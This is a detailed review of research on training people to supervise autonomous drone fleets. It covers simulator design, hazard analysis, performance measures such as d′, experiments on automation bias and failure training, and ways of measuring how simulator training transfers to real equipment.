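*Toward Human-Centered Swarm Control* (Eraslan and Gupta, 2025) describes a much more immersive simulator for rescue missions. MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations, computes how the drones fly, and the game engine Unity draws the scene. The trainee wears a virtual-reality headset and flies a lead drone with a joystick while two followers keep formation, for example in a triangle. A follower leaves the formation to fly around an obstacle, then returns. The trainee can look through any drone's camera, and sounds warn of obstacles and changes in the formation.

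The simulator can log head and hand movements, control delays and departures from the planned path. Eraslan and Gupta suggest starting trainees on basic formation flying and later adding obstacles, difficult terrain and faults. They had not yet tested the simulator with users.

The trainee steers one drone the whole time and the followers need almost nothing from the trainee, so this simulator gives little practice in supervising a team. HutSim looks far plainer but gives more of that practice.

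### Realistic software or realistic graphics?

Much of a supervisor's skill is predicting what the machines will do. The autonomy software determines how drones divide up an area, when they return to base and what they do if they lose their communications link. If the simulator uses an imitation of that software that behaves differently, trainees will learn to expect the wrong things, even if the graphics are realistic.

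The Norwegian programme offers some support for this. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of people training to supervise up to three Valkyrie drones in a simulator and in real flight. The drones' automatic fallback worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low. But the trainees still weren't sure which sensor information took priority or whether a drone would continue its task, and better scenery wouldn't have resolved either uncertainty.

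Hafeneder argues that simulator makers should connect the real drone system to the simulator instead of developing a substitute. Small drones get frequent software updates and may be obsolete within a few years, so a substitute soon stops matching the original. But the simulator can then use only the functions that the manufacturer makes available, and every model needs its own connection. Hafeneder counted about 25 models at one event for French drone makers.

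Hafeneder works for a simulator maker, Thales, and gives no data on training results. Nobody seems to have trained one group of supervisors on the real software with plain graphics and another on an imitation with fine graphics. The case for real software therefore rests mostly on reasoning. I'd qualify it in one respect:

 graphics matter when the picture itself is the evidence. A supervisor who has to tell a hiker from a warm rock needs images as ambiguous as the real ones.

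Simulators also lose realism when their parts represent the same scene differently. In the Norwegian set-up, MASIM and VBS4 build their landscapes from the same source but model trees and buildings differently, so the heights don't quite match. A drone could report a target that the camera view shows hidden behind a tree.

Humann and colleagues warn that it is easy to build unrealistic assumptions about flight time, power and camera resolution into a simulation. Their own miniature drones fly for about 15 minutes, and less with anything attached. They also cite experiments in which people showed stronger physical signs of stress with real robots than with simulated ones. This difference probably matters more for someone standing among the robots than for someone in a control room.

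A convincing display could mislead trainees. In another testbed in their report, the user directs drones and ground vehicles to rescue residents from a wildfire, while two hidden people control the drones' behaviour. This is a good way to study how people talk to a swarm, but trainees would learn the habits of those two people instead of how autonomous drones behave.

### From a hazard analysis to a scenario

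Many accidents happen when every component works, so an instructor who chooses faults only by listing the components that break most often will miss these accidents. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find them. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), it covers risks that come from interactions between parts, including people and organisations, while older methods miss these risks because they examine the parts separately.

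STPA treats the supervisor and the software as controllers that give commands based on their models of the situation. Accidents often occur when those models are wrong. Sassofia's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), a slide deck, lists four ways a command can be unsafe. Each can be the basis for an event in a search exercise with six drones.

| Unsafe control action | Example in a search | Event for the script |
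|---|---|---|
| A necessary command never comes | Nobody reassigns the area of a drone that has lost its link | Cut a drone's link when it has searched half its area |
| Someone gives an unsafe command | The supervisor sends another drone low behind the same ridge | Keep the dead spot there, so that the other drone loses its link too |
| A command comes too early or too late | The supervisor recalls a drone that no longer has the battery to get home | Raise a headwind on the route back |
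| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | A drone keeps circling a false detection while its own area goes unsearched | Report a warm rock as a person |

Stensrud and colleagues used STPA-Coordination, an extension of STPA for analyzing how several people and machines work together. They defined the losses and hazards, then mapped who controls what, including the instructor and the fallback software. Next they looked for unsafe control actions across nine elements of coordination, such as authority, communication and predictability. Finally, they wrote scenarios that could lead to a loss and derived design requirements.

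Valkyrie trainees worked in pairs. One assigned tasks and studied what the drones found, while the other handled launches, landings and batteries, and they swapped roles midway. Around the swap, people sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks. During flights with several drones, so many alerts arrived that people missed some or responded late.

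An instructor could turn these findings into a scenario by calling for a role swap just as one drone runs low on battery and two others report detections. The paper's training advice is more general, recommending scenarios in which opponents change their behaviour. Its evidence is also thin, because it concentrates on two practice sessions on one day in February 2024, and strong gusts interrupted one of them. The paper credits the analysis with improving coordination, but it has no comparison group to support that claim.

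### One session with six search drones

The following session is an invented example, in which one trainee looks for a missing hiker in wooded hills.

**Briefing.** The instructor points out the hiker's last known position and a no-fly zone. The trainee also learns the fallback rule for a drone that loses its link, which is to climb, wait one minute for contact and then fly home. The trainee marks how likely the hiker is to be in each part of the map and assigns the six drones. The drone simulator in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) also includes the marking step.

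Nothing goes wrong in the first 10 minutes. Halsør and colleagues found that supervisors cope easily at the start but have trouble later, when drones return to recharge and others replace them. The script therefore introduces no faults until the first battery change.

At minute 10, the simulation freezes and the screen goes blank. The trainee answers questions about where drone 4 is, which area no drone has searched yet, and which drone will have to return first. The run then resumes.

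At minute 14, drones 1 and 2 return to recharge. The instructor cuts the link to drone 4 while it is behind a ridge, and its icon stops moving. The trainee should notice, let drone 4 run its fallback routine, keep other drones away from the area where the link dropped, and reassign the unsearched area.

At minute 15, a voice announces that drone 3 has detected something. *Certifying Unmanned Systems* (Stensrud, Berby and colleagues, 2025) describes similar spoken alerts on the Valkyrie course. The picture shows a pale shape, so the trainee sends the drone round for another angle, which shows that it's a warm rock. Thirty seconds after drone 3's alert, drone 6 detects the real hiker. The script recreates a failure from the Norwegian experiments, in which a supervisor became so absorbed in checking possible targets in one area that he missed important events elsewhere.

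**At minute 17**, the simulation freezes again, and the instructor asks where several of the drones are, including drone 4. The display still shows drone 4 behind the ridge, but a trainee who noticed the lost link and remembers the fallback rule will know that it's on its way home. Because the question draws attention to drone 4, only what the trainee did before the freeze counts as noticing the fault.

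**After the run.** At minute 25 the exercise ends and the trainee rates the workload. The after-action review, a structured discussion of the recording, starts immediately. The instructor asks what the trainee thought was happening at minute 15, then replays that minute with the true positions beside the trainee's screen. The replay shows that the trainee left the alert for the hiker unopened for 95 seconds. There are other ways to review a run. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) compares a purpose-built viewer with a screen recording and a purely verbal account.

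### Measuring the trainee's performance

Freeze questions test situation awareness. To choose them, a designer can start with the supervisor's goals, list the decisions those goals require and ask what the supervisor must know for each decision. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) did this for a swarm searching for a target. The supervisor has to know the robots' positions and the time left, understand how many robots are near the target, and predict how the robots will be spread out a few seconds later. The simulator's record contains the right answers to the questions.

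Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own awareness are easier to use, and Eraslan and Gupta plan to include one, but people who have missed something don't know it. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices were about as confident as experienced people. Freezes interrupt the work, and trainees may start memorising positions to prepare for them, though varying the timing and the questions helps.

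The usual form for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. A single score of 70 means little, but a fall from 70 to 50 on equally hard missions suggests that the work has become easier for that trainee. Low workload isn't always a good sign. The Wing delivery pilots, for example, reported their lowest workload just when their situation awareness fell.

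Response time is more useful when the instructor splits it into stages. In the example, the trainee took 95 seconds to open the alert for the hiker and perhaps another 20 to confirm it. The delay was in noticing the alert, so practice at interpreting images wouldn't fix it. Cooley and Oswalt (2024), in *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, propose using response time and gaze to measure trust, reasoning that people who trust an alarm act without checking it. They present no data, and a slow response can also mean the person was busy. Checking is also the right response to an unreliable sensor, so less checking doesn't necessarily mean better-calibrated reliance.

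When a drone reports a possible person, the supervisor confirms or rejects the report. Confirming a real person is a hit, and confirming a rock is a false alarm. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a trainee who confirms everything gets 100% hits. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two to measure how well someone can tell real targets from false ones:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

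The function $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

Suppose that over several sessions a trainee sees 50 real people and 50 false targets, and confirms 40 of the people and five of the false targets. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 10%, so

$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.10) = 0.84 - (-1.28) \approx 2.1$$

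Someone who guesses has equal rates of hits and false alarms, and a d′ of zero.

Another trainee might have 95% hits and 32% false alarms, which also gives a d′ of about 2.1. Both trainees can tell people from rocks equally well, but this trainee needs less evidence before saying yes. That may be the better policy in a search for a hiker, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss may lead to a death. It would be much worse for a drone that drops weapons. Instructors therefore need to see both rates as well as d′.

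HARIS uses a simpler score, the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. This can reward guessing. If half the targets are casualties, someone who guesses eight times a minute scores 8 × 0.5 = 4, while someone who classifies four a minute with 90% accuracy scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

d′ needs a lot of cases to be reliable. With ten real and ten false targets, one extra hit would raise the first trainee's hit rate from 80% to 90% and d′ from 2.1 to 2.6. A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly before calculating it. An instructor can see what went wrong in a single 25-minute search, but there are too few detections to rank one trainee above another.

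## Which training methods improve supervision?

A simulator can stage almost any exercise, so an instructor has to choose what trainees practise. In military drone training, people normally learn to fly first and then learn their particular aircraft. The US Department of Defense has largely kept to this order even as software has taken over more of the flying, according to the Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Experimental Overview*, which describes an experiment at Duke University. Flying courses take time and money, and someone who only places waypoints on a map may never use most of what they learned there.

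### Must a supervisor learn to do the job by hand?

Bainbridge's argument about fading skills suggests that supervisors should at least have done the job themselves. The Humans and Autonomy Lab tested this with one small drone in a project with the US Office of Naval Research. The lab planned for 36 participants from the university, in three groups.

| Group | Learned to fly with | Flew the mission with | Payment |
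|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | Joysticks | Joysticks | $40 |
| Combined | Joysticks and waypoints | Waypoints | $50 |
| Supervisory only | Waypoints | Waypoints | $25 |

Participants used the joysticks to control the drone's height, rotation and sideways movement directly. To use waypoints, they marked points on a map and the drone flew between them on its own. The payments reflected how long each course took. The full course had six modules, which covered drone basics, the app, takeoff and landing, navigation, the camera and emergencies. The supervisory-only group skipped navigation and emergencies. The Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Training Overview* describes the check ride at the end of the full course, in which the trainee had to steer round obstacles, pass through gates, count the black marks on a panel and fly back.

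Each participant then flew a mission in which an earthquake had damaged a nuclear reactor and it was too dangerous to send people in. The participant used a floor plan to fly the drone through the building to a control panel, and read the reactor's status. An explosion then sounded, and the researchers changed the building so that the drone could not leave by the route it had taken in. The participant had to work out what had changed and plan a new route. The researchers measured the time to reach the panel, the accuracy of the reading, the time to get back, and crashes.

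The researchers expected people using waypoints to do better than people using joysticks while everything went to plan. Among those using waypoints, they expected manual training to help only after the explosion.

Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reported that people trained only in supervisory skills did better than those trained only in manual skills, as expected. But the group trained in both did poorly, despite having the longest course. Kim concluded that extra training can damage skills people already have.

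Zhou, Zhu and colleagues reported the first result more cautiously in *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*. People tended to complete the task more often with the supervisory controls, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also fitted hidden Markov models, which infer a person's unseen strategy from the sequence of their commands. In this analysis, people who had trained on both sets of controls were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people who had trained only on the supervisory ones. The paper is probably a second analysis of the same flights, since Kim is a co-author and the groups match. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent findings.

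Mode confusion may explain why more training would make people worse. The term, which is among the keywords of Kim's thesis, means that a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode from the one it is in. For example, someone used to joysticks might expect the drone to stop when they let go, but a drone following waypoints flies on to the next one. The result from the models fits this explanation well, because a confused person would choose the wrong action at the wrong time.

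The result also fits more ordinary explanations. The combined group may have had less practice with waypoints. The payments were $50 for the combined course and $65 in total for the two separate courses, so if payment tracked training time, the combined course was shorter than the other two together. Some of the difference is presumably basic material on drones that didn't need to be taught twice, but some may have been flying practice. The combined group also had the longest session before the mission and may have been tired. And with about 12 people in each group, two or three bad flights could lower the average. Zhou and colleagues leave open what part trust played. A better-controlled experiment would give everyone the same number of hours with waypoints and give the comparison group an equally tiring task in place of the joystick lessons.

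In *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people searched for targets with drones. At the lowest level of automation they searched the images themselves, while at the highest, software presented its best guess at a target and was occasionally wrong. Only some participants first had skill-based training, which is practice in the low-level work that automation takes over.

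The training did not affect search time, but novices who had it and then worked with the automated search misclassified more targets. The researchers suggest automation bias as the cause. Mode confusion isn't an obvious explanation, because the mistake was misjudging a picture. Perhaps people who have done a tedious job by hand are happier to leave it to the software. That would be a reason to follow manual practice with practice at catching the software's errors.

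More experienced people in the study made significantly fewer misclassifications when the automation was wrong. That doesn't mean more of the same training would help novices, because the study can't show whether experience made people better judges or whether better judges had stayed in the work. A few years on the job may also teach quite different things from a few hours of lessons.

None of this settles Bainbridge's main worry, which was about people who have to take over. The combined group in the reactor mission used waypoints throughout, even after the explosion, so their joystick skills could help them only indirectly. Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, tested what happens when people end up flying by hand. Twenty students at Colorado State University learned basic manoeuvres in a US Air Force simulator of the Predator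 drone. Training had three blocks, and in the second, half the students had an autopilot to help with some of the manoeuvres. Everyone then had to land the aircraft, a task they had never practised that combined the skills they had learned. The students who had used the autopilot landed worse.

Blitch followed up experiments by Clegg and colleagues in which people learned to run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Automation helped trainees at first, but the advantage disappeared as they improved. When the researchers removed the automation for the final test, performance fell among people who had received it automatically during training. Withdrawing it gradually didn't prevent the drop. A trainee who scores well with automation may therefore be less ready than they appear.

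The results are compatible if people do best at what they have practised. Instructors apply the same idea when they follow part-task practice with work on a live robot, or make scenarios unpredictable. So the need for manual training depends on what happens when the automation cannot continue. If a drone that loses its link flies itself home, as in the Valkyrie system, the supervisor has little use for joystick skills. If a person has to take the controls, they need to practise doing so, and a flying course at the start of a career won't keep the skill fresh.

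### Practising with automation that fails

Supervisors also have to catch the software's mistakes, and telling them that software makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey showed this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which five subsystems keep conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within range. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair.

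Such an aid can miss a fault or misdiagnose it. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks a fault because they relied on the alarm, and a commission error when they follow a wrong diagnosis.

The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following instructions. The experiment went as follows:

1. In a four-hour session, everyone learned to find and manage faults by hand.
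2. On another day, they learned to use the aid. The researchers told everyone that it could fail and that they should check it.
3. For one group, the aid stayed silent on two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave feedback on which faults each person had detected. For the other group, the aid worked perfectly.
4. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It stayed silent on the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

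At the first silent failure, 80% of the people who had only been warned about silent failures missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them during practice. The groups were very small (18% is two people out of eleven), but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The group with practice also checked more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14. That is a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a training effect.

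The people who missed the fault had spent four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had been explicitly warned. Everyone had the manual practice, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The practice may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't stop these people from missing the fault.

By the second silent failure, the untrained group had caught up: 22% of them missed it, compared with 18% of the trained group. One surprise on the job had taught them about as much as the training taught the others. The advantage of training is that the first surprise happens in a simulator, which matters a great deal if missing a fault in real operations could bring a drone down on a road.

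However, the training did not help people catch wrong diagnoses. At the last fault, 74% of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Before that, both groups had been checking about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely when the aid was silent.

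People seem to learn which part of the machine to distrust and keep trusting the rest. This is sensible if the rest is reliable, but it could be dangerous in a fleet, because a trainee may have seen only the failures that the instructor thought of.

A later experiment with 45 people suggests that training with one kind of automation failure can leave people unprepared for another. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the aid could miss faults but that they could trust any diagnosis it gave. The differences in trust created by the training disappeared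 during the test.

Seeing an aid fail may help people catch a failure of the same kind later in the session. In another experiment with the life-support simulation, 88 engineering students worked with the aid for up to two hours, and half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the start. When a wrong diagnosis came at the end, two of these 44 people followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones (20%). Whether there were five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference. People's reported trust in the aid slowly recovered after the early failure, but they kept checking it. Two hours is much shorter than months of reliable service, so instructors can't assume that one exercise a year is enough.

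In the same experiment, some people checked the right readings but didn't take them in. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers asked them straight afterwards what the readings had been, four of the five answered incorrectly. An instructor who counted the checks in the recording would pass these people. It would be better to stop the exercise and ask what the last reading was.

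*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, in experts or novices. This conflicts less than it seems to with the experiments on training with failures, because that training reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. Simple practice with a system that always works also presumably prepares people poorly for failures.

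For a simulator like the one in the hiker exercise, this means injecting every kind of failure that matters. A false alarm from a warm rock gives trainees practice in doubting detections, but not in handling a drone that flies over the hiker and reports nothing, which is the more dangerous failure in a search. Trainees should also encounter a fallback routine that goes wrong and a battery reading that is too high.

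Extra checking can reduce the number of machines one person can supervise, an effect these experiments didn't measure. The trained group called up about a third more readings. If a supervisor spent a third more time on each drone (20 seconds instead of 15), the fan-out in the earlier example, with 60 seconds of neglect time, would fall from five drones to four. Good training would therefore also teach people where to check less. An exercise can do this by scoring both missed faults and time wasted checking reliable functions.

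### Worked examples for fixed procedures

Some of a supervisor's work follows a set procedure, such as reporting what a drone has found. An instructor can teach these procedures with faded worked examples, starting with a complete example and gradually removing parts until the trainee does everything alone. This way, beginners don't have to work out the whole procedure at once. The method has worked well in subjects like mathematics and engineering, where problems have clear steps.

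Stewart, Bruce and Dean (2013), in *Training Aviation Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills at Home Station*, tested this method on 62 US Army soldiers who had recently finished specialist drone-crew training. Drone crews increasingly work alongside scout helicopters and have to send them short, exact reports. In the experiment, the soldiers read a story about a mission and used a laptop to choose the right facts for each line of a report from multiple-choice answers.

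Each soldier learned one of two reports. The spot report says how many people the drone has seen, what they are doing, where and when, and what the crew will do next. The battle damage assessment has eight lines and describes the result of an attack. The soldiers learned their report in one of three ways:

- With backwards fading, the first report was complete except for its last line, which the soldier filled in. The next lacked the last two lines, and so on until the soldier wrote a whole report.
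- Adaptive fading worked in the same way, except that any line a soldier got wrong appeared already filled in next time.
- In self-directed study, soldiers looked through finished reports at their own pace, hiding or revealing lines as they liked.

Two days later, they had to produce two perfect reports in a row about new situations. Averaged over both types of report, no method was significantly more accurate than the others, but the best method depended on the type. Adaptive fading gave the best accuracy for the spot report, which 85% of those who practised it already knew very well, and backwards fading gave the best accuracy for the damage assessment, which only 35% knew very well.

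Stewart and colleagues suggest using backwards fading for new procedures and adaptive fading to maintain skill in familiar ones. They had roughly predicted this pattern, so it is more believable than one found by searching the data. But each combination of report and method had only about ten soldiers, and every average lay between 93% and 100% because soldiers had to keep going until they got it right. The less familiar report was also harder, so the pattern may have more to do with difficulty than with familiarity. In their summary, they write that both kinds of fading beat self-directed study, but the overall comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. The methods didn't differ significantly in the time or number of attempts soldiers needed, either.

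The method would be easy to adapt to training for a lost radio link in a drone fleet. The simulator could first show a complete response, in which the supervisor notices the frozen icon, lets the fallback run, moves other drones away from the dead spot and reassigns the unsearched area. In the next run the trainee would do only the reassigning, then the last two steps in the run after that, and so on. Noticing the frozen icon would come last, which suits it because it's the hardest step to do unprompted. A fixed procedure also teaches this step least well, because a supervisor with a lost drone may not know that anything has happened, whereas a soldier filling in a report knows that the report is due.

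### Can people train their attention?

If noticing is the difficulty, training attention directly would be useful, but there is little evidence for this. *The Effects of Dichotic Listening in Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Pilot Efficiency* (Miller, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using dichotic listening, in which headphones play a different stream of speech in each ear and the listener has to follow one and ignore the other. A drone pilot does something similar when a crew member talks over air traffic control.

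In one study, 29 students steered a simulated drone along a path with the keyboard. They heard strings of four letters in one ear and radio chatter in the other. They had to remember and type the letters, and in every fifth trial the chatter included orders to change altitude. Students remembered fewer letters when the orders came at the same time as the letters, but not when the two came one after the other. The timing did not affect how well they steered, which suggests that steering draws on a different mental resource from listening.

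The experiment measured how much divided attention hurt performance, but didn't train anyone to reduce that effect. As evidence that training can help, Miller and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Tallus and colleagues. Participants practised reporting syllables from the left ear while ignoring the right, which is hard because most people hear speech better with the right ear. They improved, and their brain activity changed. But picking out syllables is very different from supervising drones. The firmer lesson is for designers, who could have the software hold back a routine message for a few seconds while another is playing.

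Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, directly compared training with alert design. Forty students with almost no drone experience flew simulated deliveries, and 32 produced usable data. Half were trained with a three-minute video and a five-minute tutorial. Order instructions appeared either in a window that popped up when needed or in one that stayed on the screen, so there were four groups of eight. Each student did four increasingly difficult tasks twice while a camera tracked their eyes.

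The training had no significant effect on speed or reported workload. On the third task, the trained groups were slower on average, at about 196 seconds compared with 183 for untrained people, but individuals varied so much that this difference means little. In the hardest task, trained people spent 77% of their viewing time on the main flight display and untrained people 70%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of steadier attention, but say that it needs more testing. People looked at the key information sooner with the pop-up window and for longer with the permanent one, but neither design made them faster overall.

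The training lasted only eight minutes, so the result doesn't show that training doesn't work. Repeating the tasks seems to have helped where the video and tutorial didn't. People were significantly faster the second time on the first three tasks, though not on the hardest. A short video probably does little to prepare supervisors.

### From one machine to a swarm

The reactor mission, the Predator landing, the listening task and the simulated deliveries all involved a single drone, so the trainee always knew which machine to attend to, and no other drone's situation got worse in the meantime. These results may not hold for someone supervising ten drones.

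Manual skill is probably less useful for supervising a team, because flying one drone by hand means neglecting the others. Training people on failures is more likely to carry over. The life-support simulation was one plant, but its five subsystems ran automatically, and participants also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a signal that came at random. That is closer to supervising five machines than flying one drone is. However, participants who doubted the aid could check the whole plant from one screen, whereas a supervisor who doubts a fleet has to choose which drone to check first. None of these experiments trained people to make that choice.

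In *Human-Swarm Robot Interaction with Different Awareness Constraints*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Kapellmann Zafra (2018) trained people to command groups of robots. The thesis reports three studies, each giving people less information than the one before.

In the first, a person could see the whole arena. Wearing Google Glass smart glasses, the person guided a leader robot around obstacles while 20 other small robots pushed a large object towards the leader.

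The second study took away the view from above. Participants had to gather a scattered swarm of simulated robots into one cluster, in an arena with walls in the way. They could connect to a robot and ask for its camera picture, its distance sensor readings or a count of the robots in its local group. They could also tell robots to gather, to follow a leader, or to pass a command on to their neighbours. They had to work out everything else themselves. Kapellmann Zafra compared untrained people with trained ones and with experts. Some of the untrained people had the view from above in their first trial and then lost it.

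The third study, with 50 participants, also limited what people knew about the objective, and it gave some participants more information about the task than others. The robots were programmed to push objects into a pile, but a wall hid part of the arena, and the robots didn't always find the gap in it by themselves.

Kapellmann Zafra concludes that limited awareness can significantly harm performance, and that proper training can overcome the effect. This is more encouraging than the eye-tracking study's result, and the training was more closely tied to the work. In the third study, people practiced in a maze, where they learned to use the screen, and in a simpler version of the real arena, where they could learn how the robots gather objects when left alone.

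Separating knowledge of the controls from knowledge of the swarm's behavior makes sense, because someone can master the controls and still be unable to predict what the swarm will do. In two of the experts' trials that Kapellmann Zafra describes in detail, the expert gave the robots time to gather into clusters before switching some of them to following and leading them through the gaps in the wall. The experts also had no view from above, so they had to know from experience that the robots would gather without their help.

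## Does simulator training carry over to real operations?

Most of the experiments on training methods tested people in the same simulator they had trained in. A higher score shows that people learned something, but they may have learned only how to use that simulator. Researchers have to test people on real machines to find out whether the learning carries over.

### How researchers measure transfer

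The basic test of whether simulator training carries over compares two groups. One trains in the simulator before moving to the real system, while the control group learns on the real system from the start. Researchers measure how long each group practises on the real system before reaching the same standard. Without a control group, they couldn't tell how much the simulator helped, because people also improve through practice on the real system.

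Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, gives two ways to express the result. Let $C$ be the average real hours the control group needs, $X$ the average real hours the simulator group needs, and $S$ the hours that group spent in the simulator. Percent transfer is the share of real training time saved:

$$\text{percent transfer} = \frac{C - X}{C} \times 100$$

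The psychologist Stanley Roscoe proposed the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the real time saved per hour in the simulator:

$$\text{transfer effectiveness ratio} = \frac{C - X}{S}$$

Suppose people need 10 hours with real drones to reach the standard, but only 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. Percent transfer is (10 − 7)/10 = 30%, and the transfer effectiveness ratio is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6, which means each simulator hour replaced 36 minutes of real training on average.

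Percent transfer doesn't account for how much simulator time was needed to save the real hours. If people had needed 20 simulator hours instead of 5 to save the same 3 real hours, percent transfer would still be 30%, but the ratio of real hours saved to simulator hours would fall from 0.6 to 0.15. Even at a ratio of 0.6, people train for 12 hours in total instead of 10, so the simulator saves money only if its hours are enough cheaper than real ones. At half the price, the 5 simulator hours cost as much as 2.5 real hours and save 3.

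Both measures can be negative. A supervisor who trained on an imitation of the drones' software might expect a drone that loses its radio link to hover, when the real one flies home. If unlearning such expectations raised the training time on real drones from 10 hours to 11, percent transfer would be −10%.

Time saved is a poor measure for emergencies, because a supervisor who loses a drone over a town doesn't get several attempts to reach the standard. Payne's guide also allows researchers to compare grades. If the control group averages 8.75 on a 12-point scale and the simulator group averages 10.5, percent transfer is 20%. For rare failures, the grade on the first attempt with the real system is probably the most useful.

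### Why each extra simulator hour saves less

The first hours in a simulator usually save the most training time on the real equipment. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this at the University of Illinois with 65 students who had never flown. They gave four groups different amounts of time in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. The table shows how many flight hours the students needed to pass the private pilot's test.

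| Simulator hours | Flight hours needed | Flight hours saved | Saved per simulator hour, overall | Saved per simulator hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three simulator hours replaced more than an hour and a half of flight time, while each of the last four replaced about ten minutes.

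One likely reason is that students quickly learn what a simulator teaches well, such as basic control by instruments and the order of steps in a procedure. The rest is mostly the feel of the real aircraft. An instructor also needs about 25 flight hours just to take a student through every manoeuvre in the test, which limits how much flight time a simulator can save.

An hour in the simulator cost $16 with an instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22. Another simulator hour therefore paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 of a flight hour. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the saving fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours. At those prices, the 11 simulator hours in the school's normal course cost $176 and saved about $165 of flying, while three hours cost $48 and saved about $114.

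The exact figures in the table are less certain than they look. They cover only the 46 students who passed, and the pass rate ranged from 93% in the three-hour group to 59% in the 11-hour group, though that difference could be due to chance. Povenmire and Roscoe also used scores from earlier flight checks to estimate when each student had reached the standard. The average savings were about the same by this method, but students varied so much that the savings could be due to chance.

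The savings may also depend on the instructors. In a 1969 experiment with the same type of trainer, 11 simulator hours saved 11 flight hours. By the same kind of measure, the saving in 1972 was 7.2 hours. The trainers were new in 1969 and the instructors were enthusiastic about them, but by 1972 the trainers often broke down and the instructors had lost patience. This difference could be chance too, but it is a reason not to treat a transfer ratio as a fixed property of a simulator.

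If an hour in a drone fleet simulator costs $100 and an hour with ten real drones and their ground crew costs $2,000, another simulator hour breaks even if it saves three minutes with the real drones. A training manager could therefore justify many more simulator hours than a flying school could, even with steeply diminishing returns.

### From a simulator to a live robot

*Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment* (McDermott, Carolan and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Army, trained 39 civilians in a simulator and tested them a week later with a real robot. They drove the robot by remote control, looked out for vehicles and classified each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. The robot was a modified radio-controlled car with three cameras, and it drove through model towns with tanks and trucks at 1:35 scale.

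The drivers were steering one machine rather than supervising several, but they had to divide their attention between the route and the vehicles beside it. That is closer to a supervisor's work than flying alone would be.

The researchers tested whether people should practise the tasks separately or together. They divided the participants into four groups, and everyone had to meet a set standard in the simulator. In the live test, participants had to find and classify every vehicle within five and a half minutes, with no collisions or wrong turns. They had up to eight runs, or 95 minutes, to meet this standard.

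| Simulator training | Extra training on the day of the live test | Minutes in simulator | Collisions on first live run | Live runs needed | Minutes driving the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Separate tasks with the real robot and its images | 38 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Separate tasks | None | 35 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Separate, then together | None | 30 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
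| Together | None | 24 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 10.9 |

The collision column shows averages for all participants, while the other columns cover only the 29 who reached the live standard, seven or eight from each group.

Recognising vehicles seems to have carried over fairly well. On the first live run, people who eventually passed found between 77% and 89% of vehicles and classified between 78% and 96% correctly, averaged by group. Driving went worse, especially for people who had practised only the separate tasks before the live test. Some of that may be due to the controls, which changed from a game controller in the simulator to a pistol grip for the real robot.

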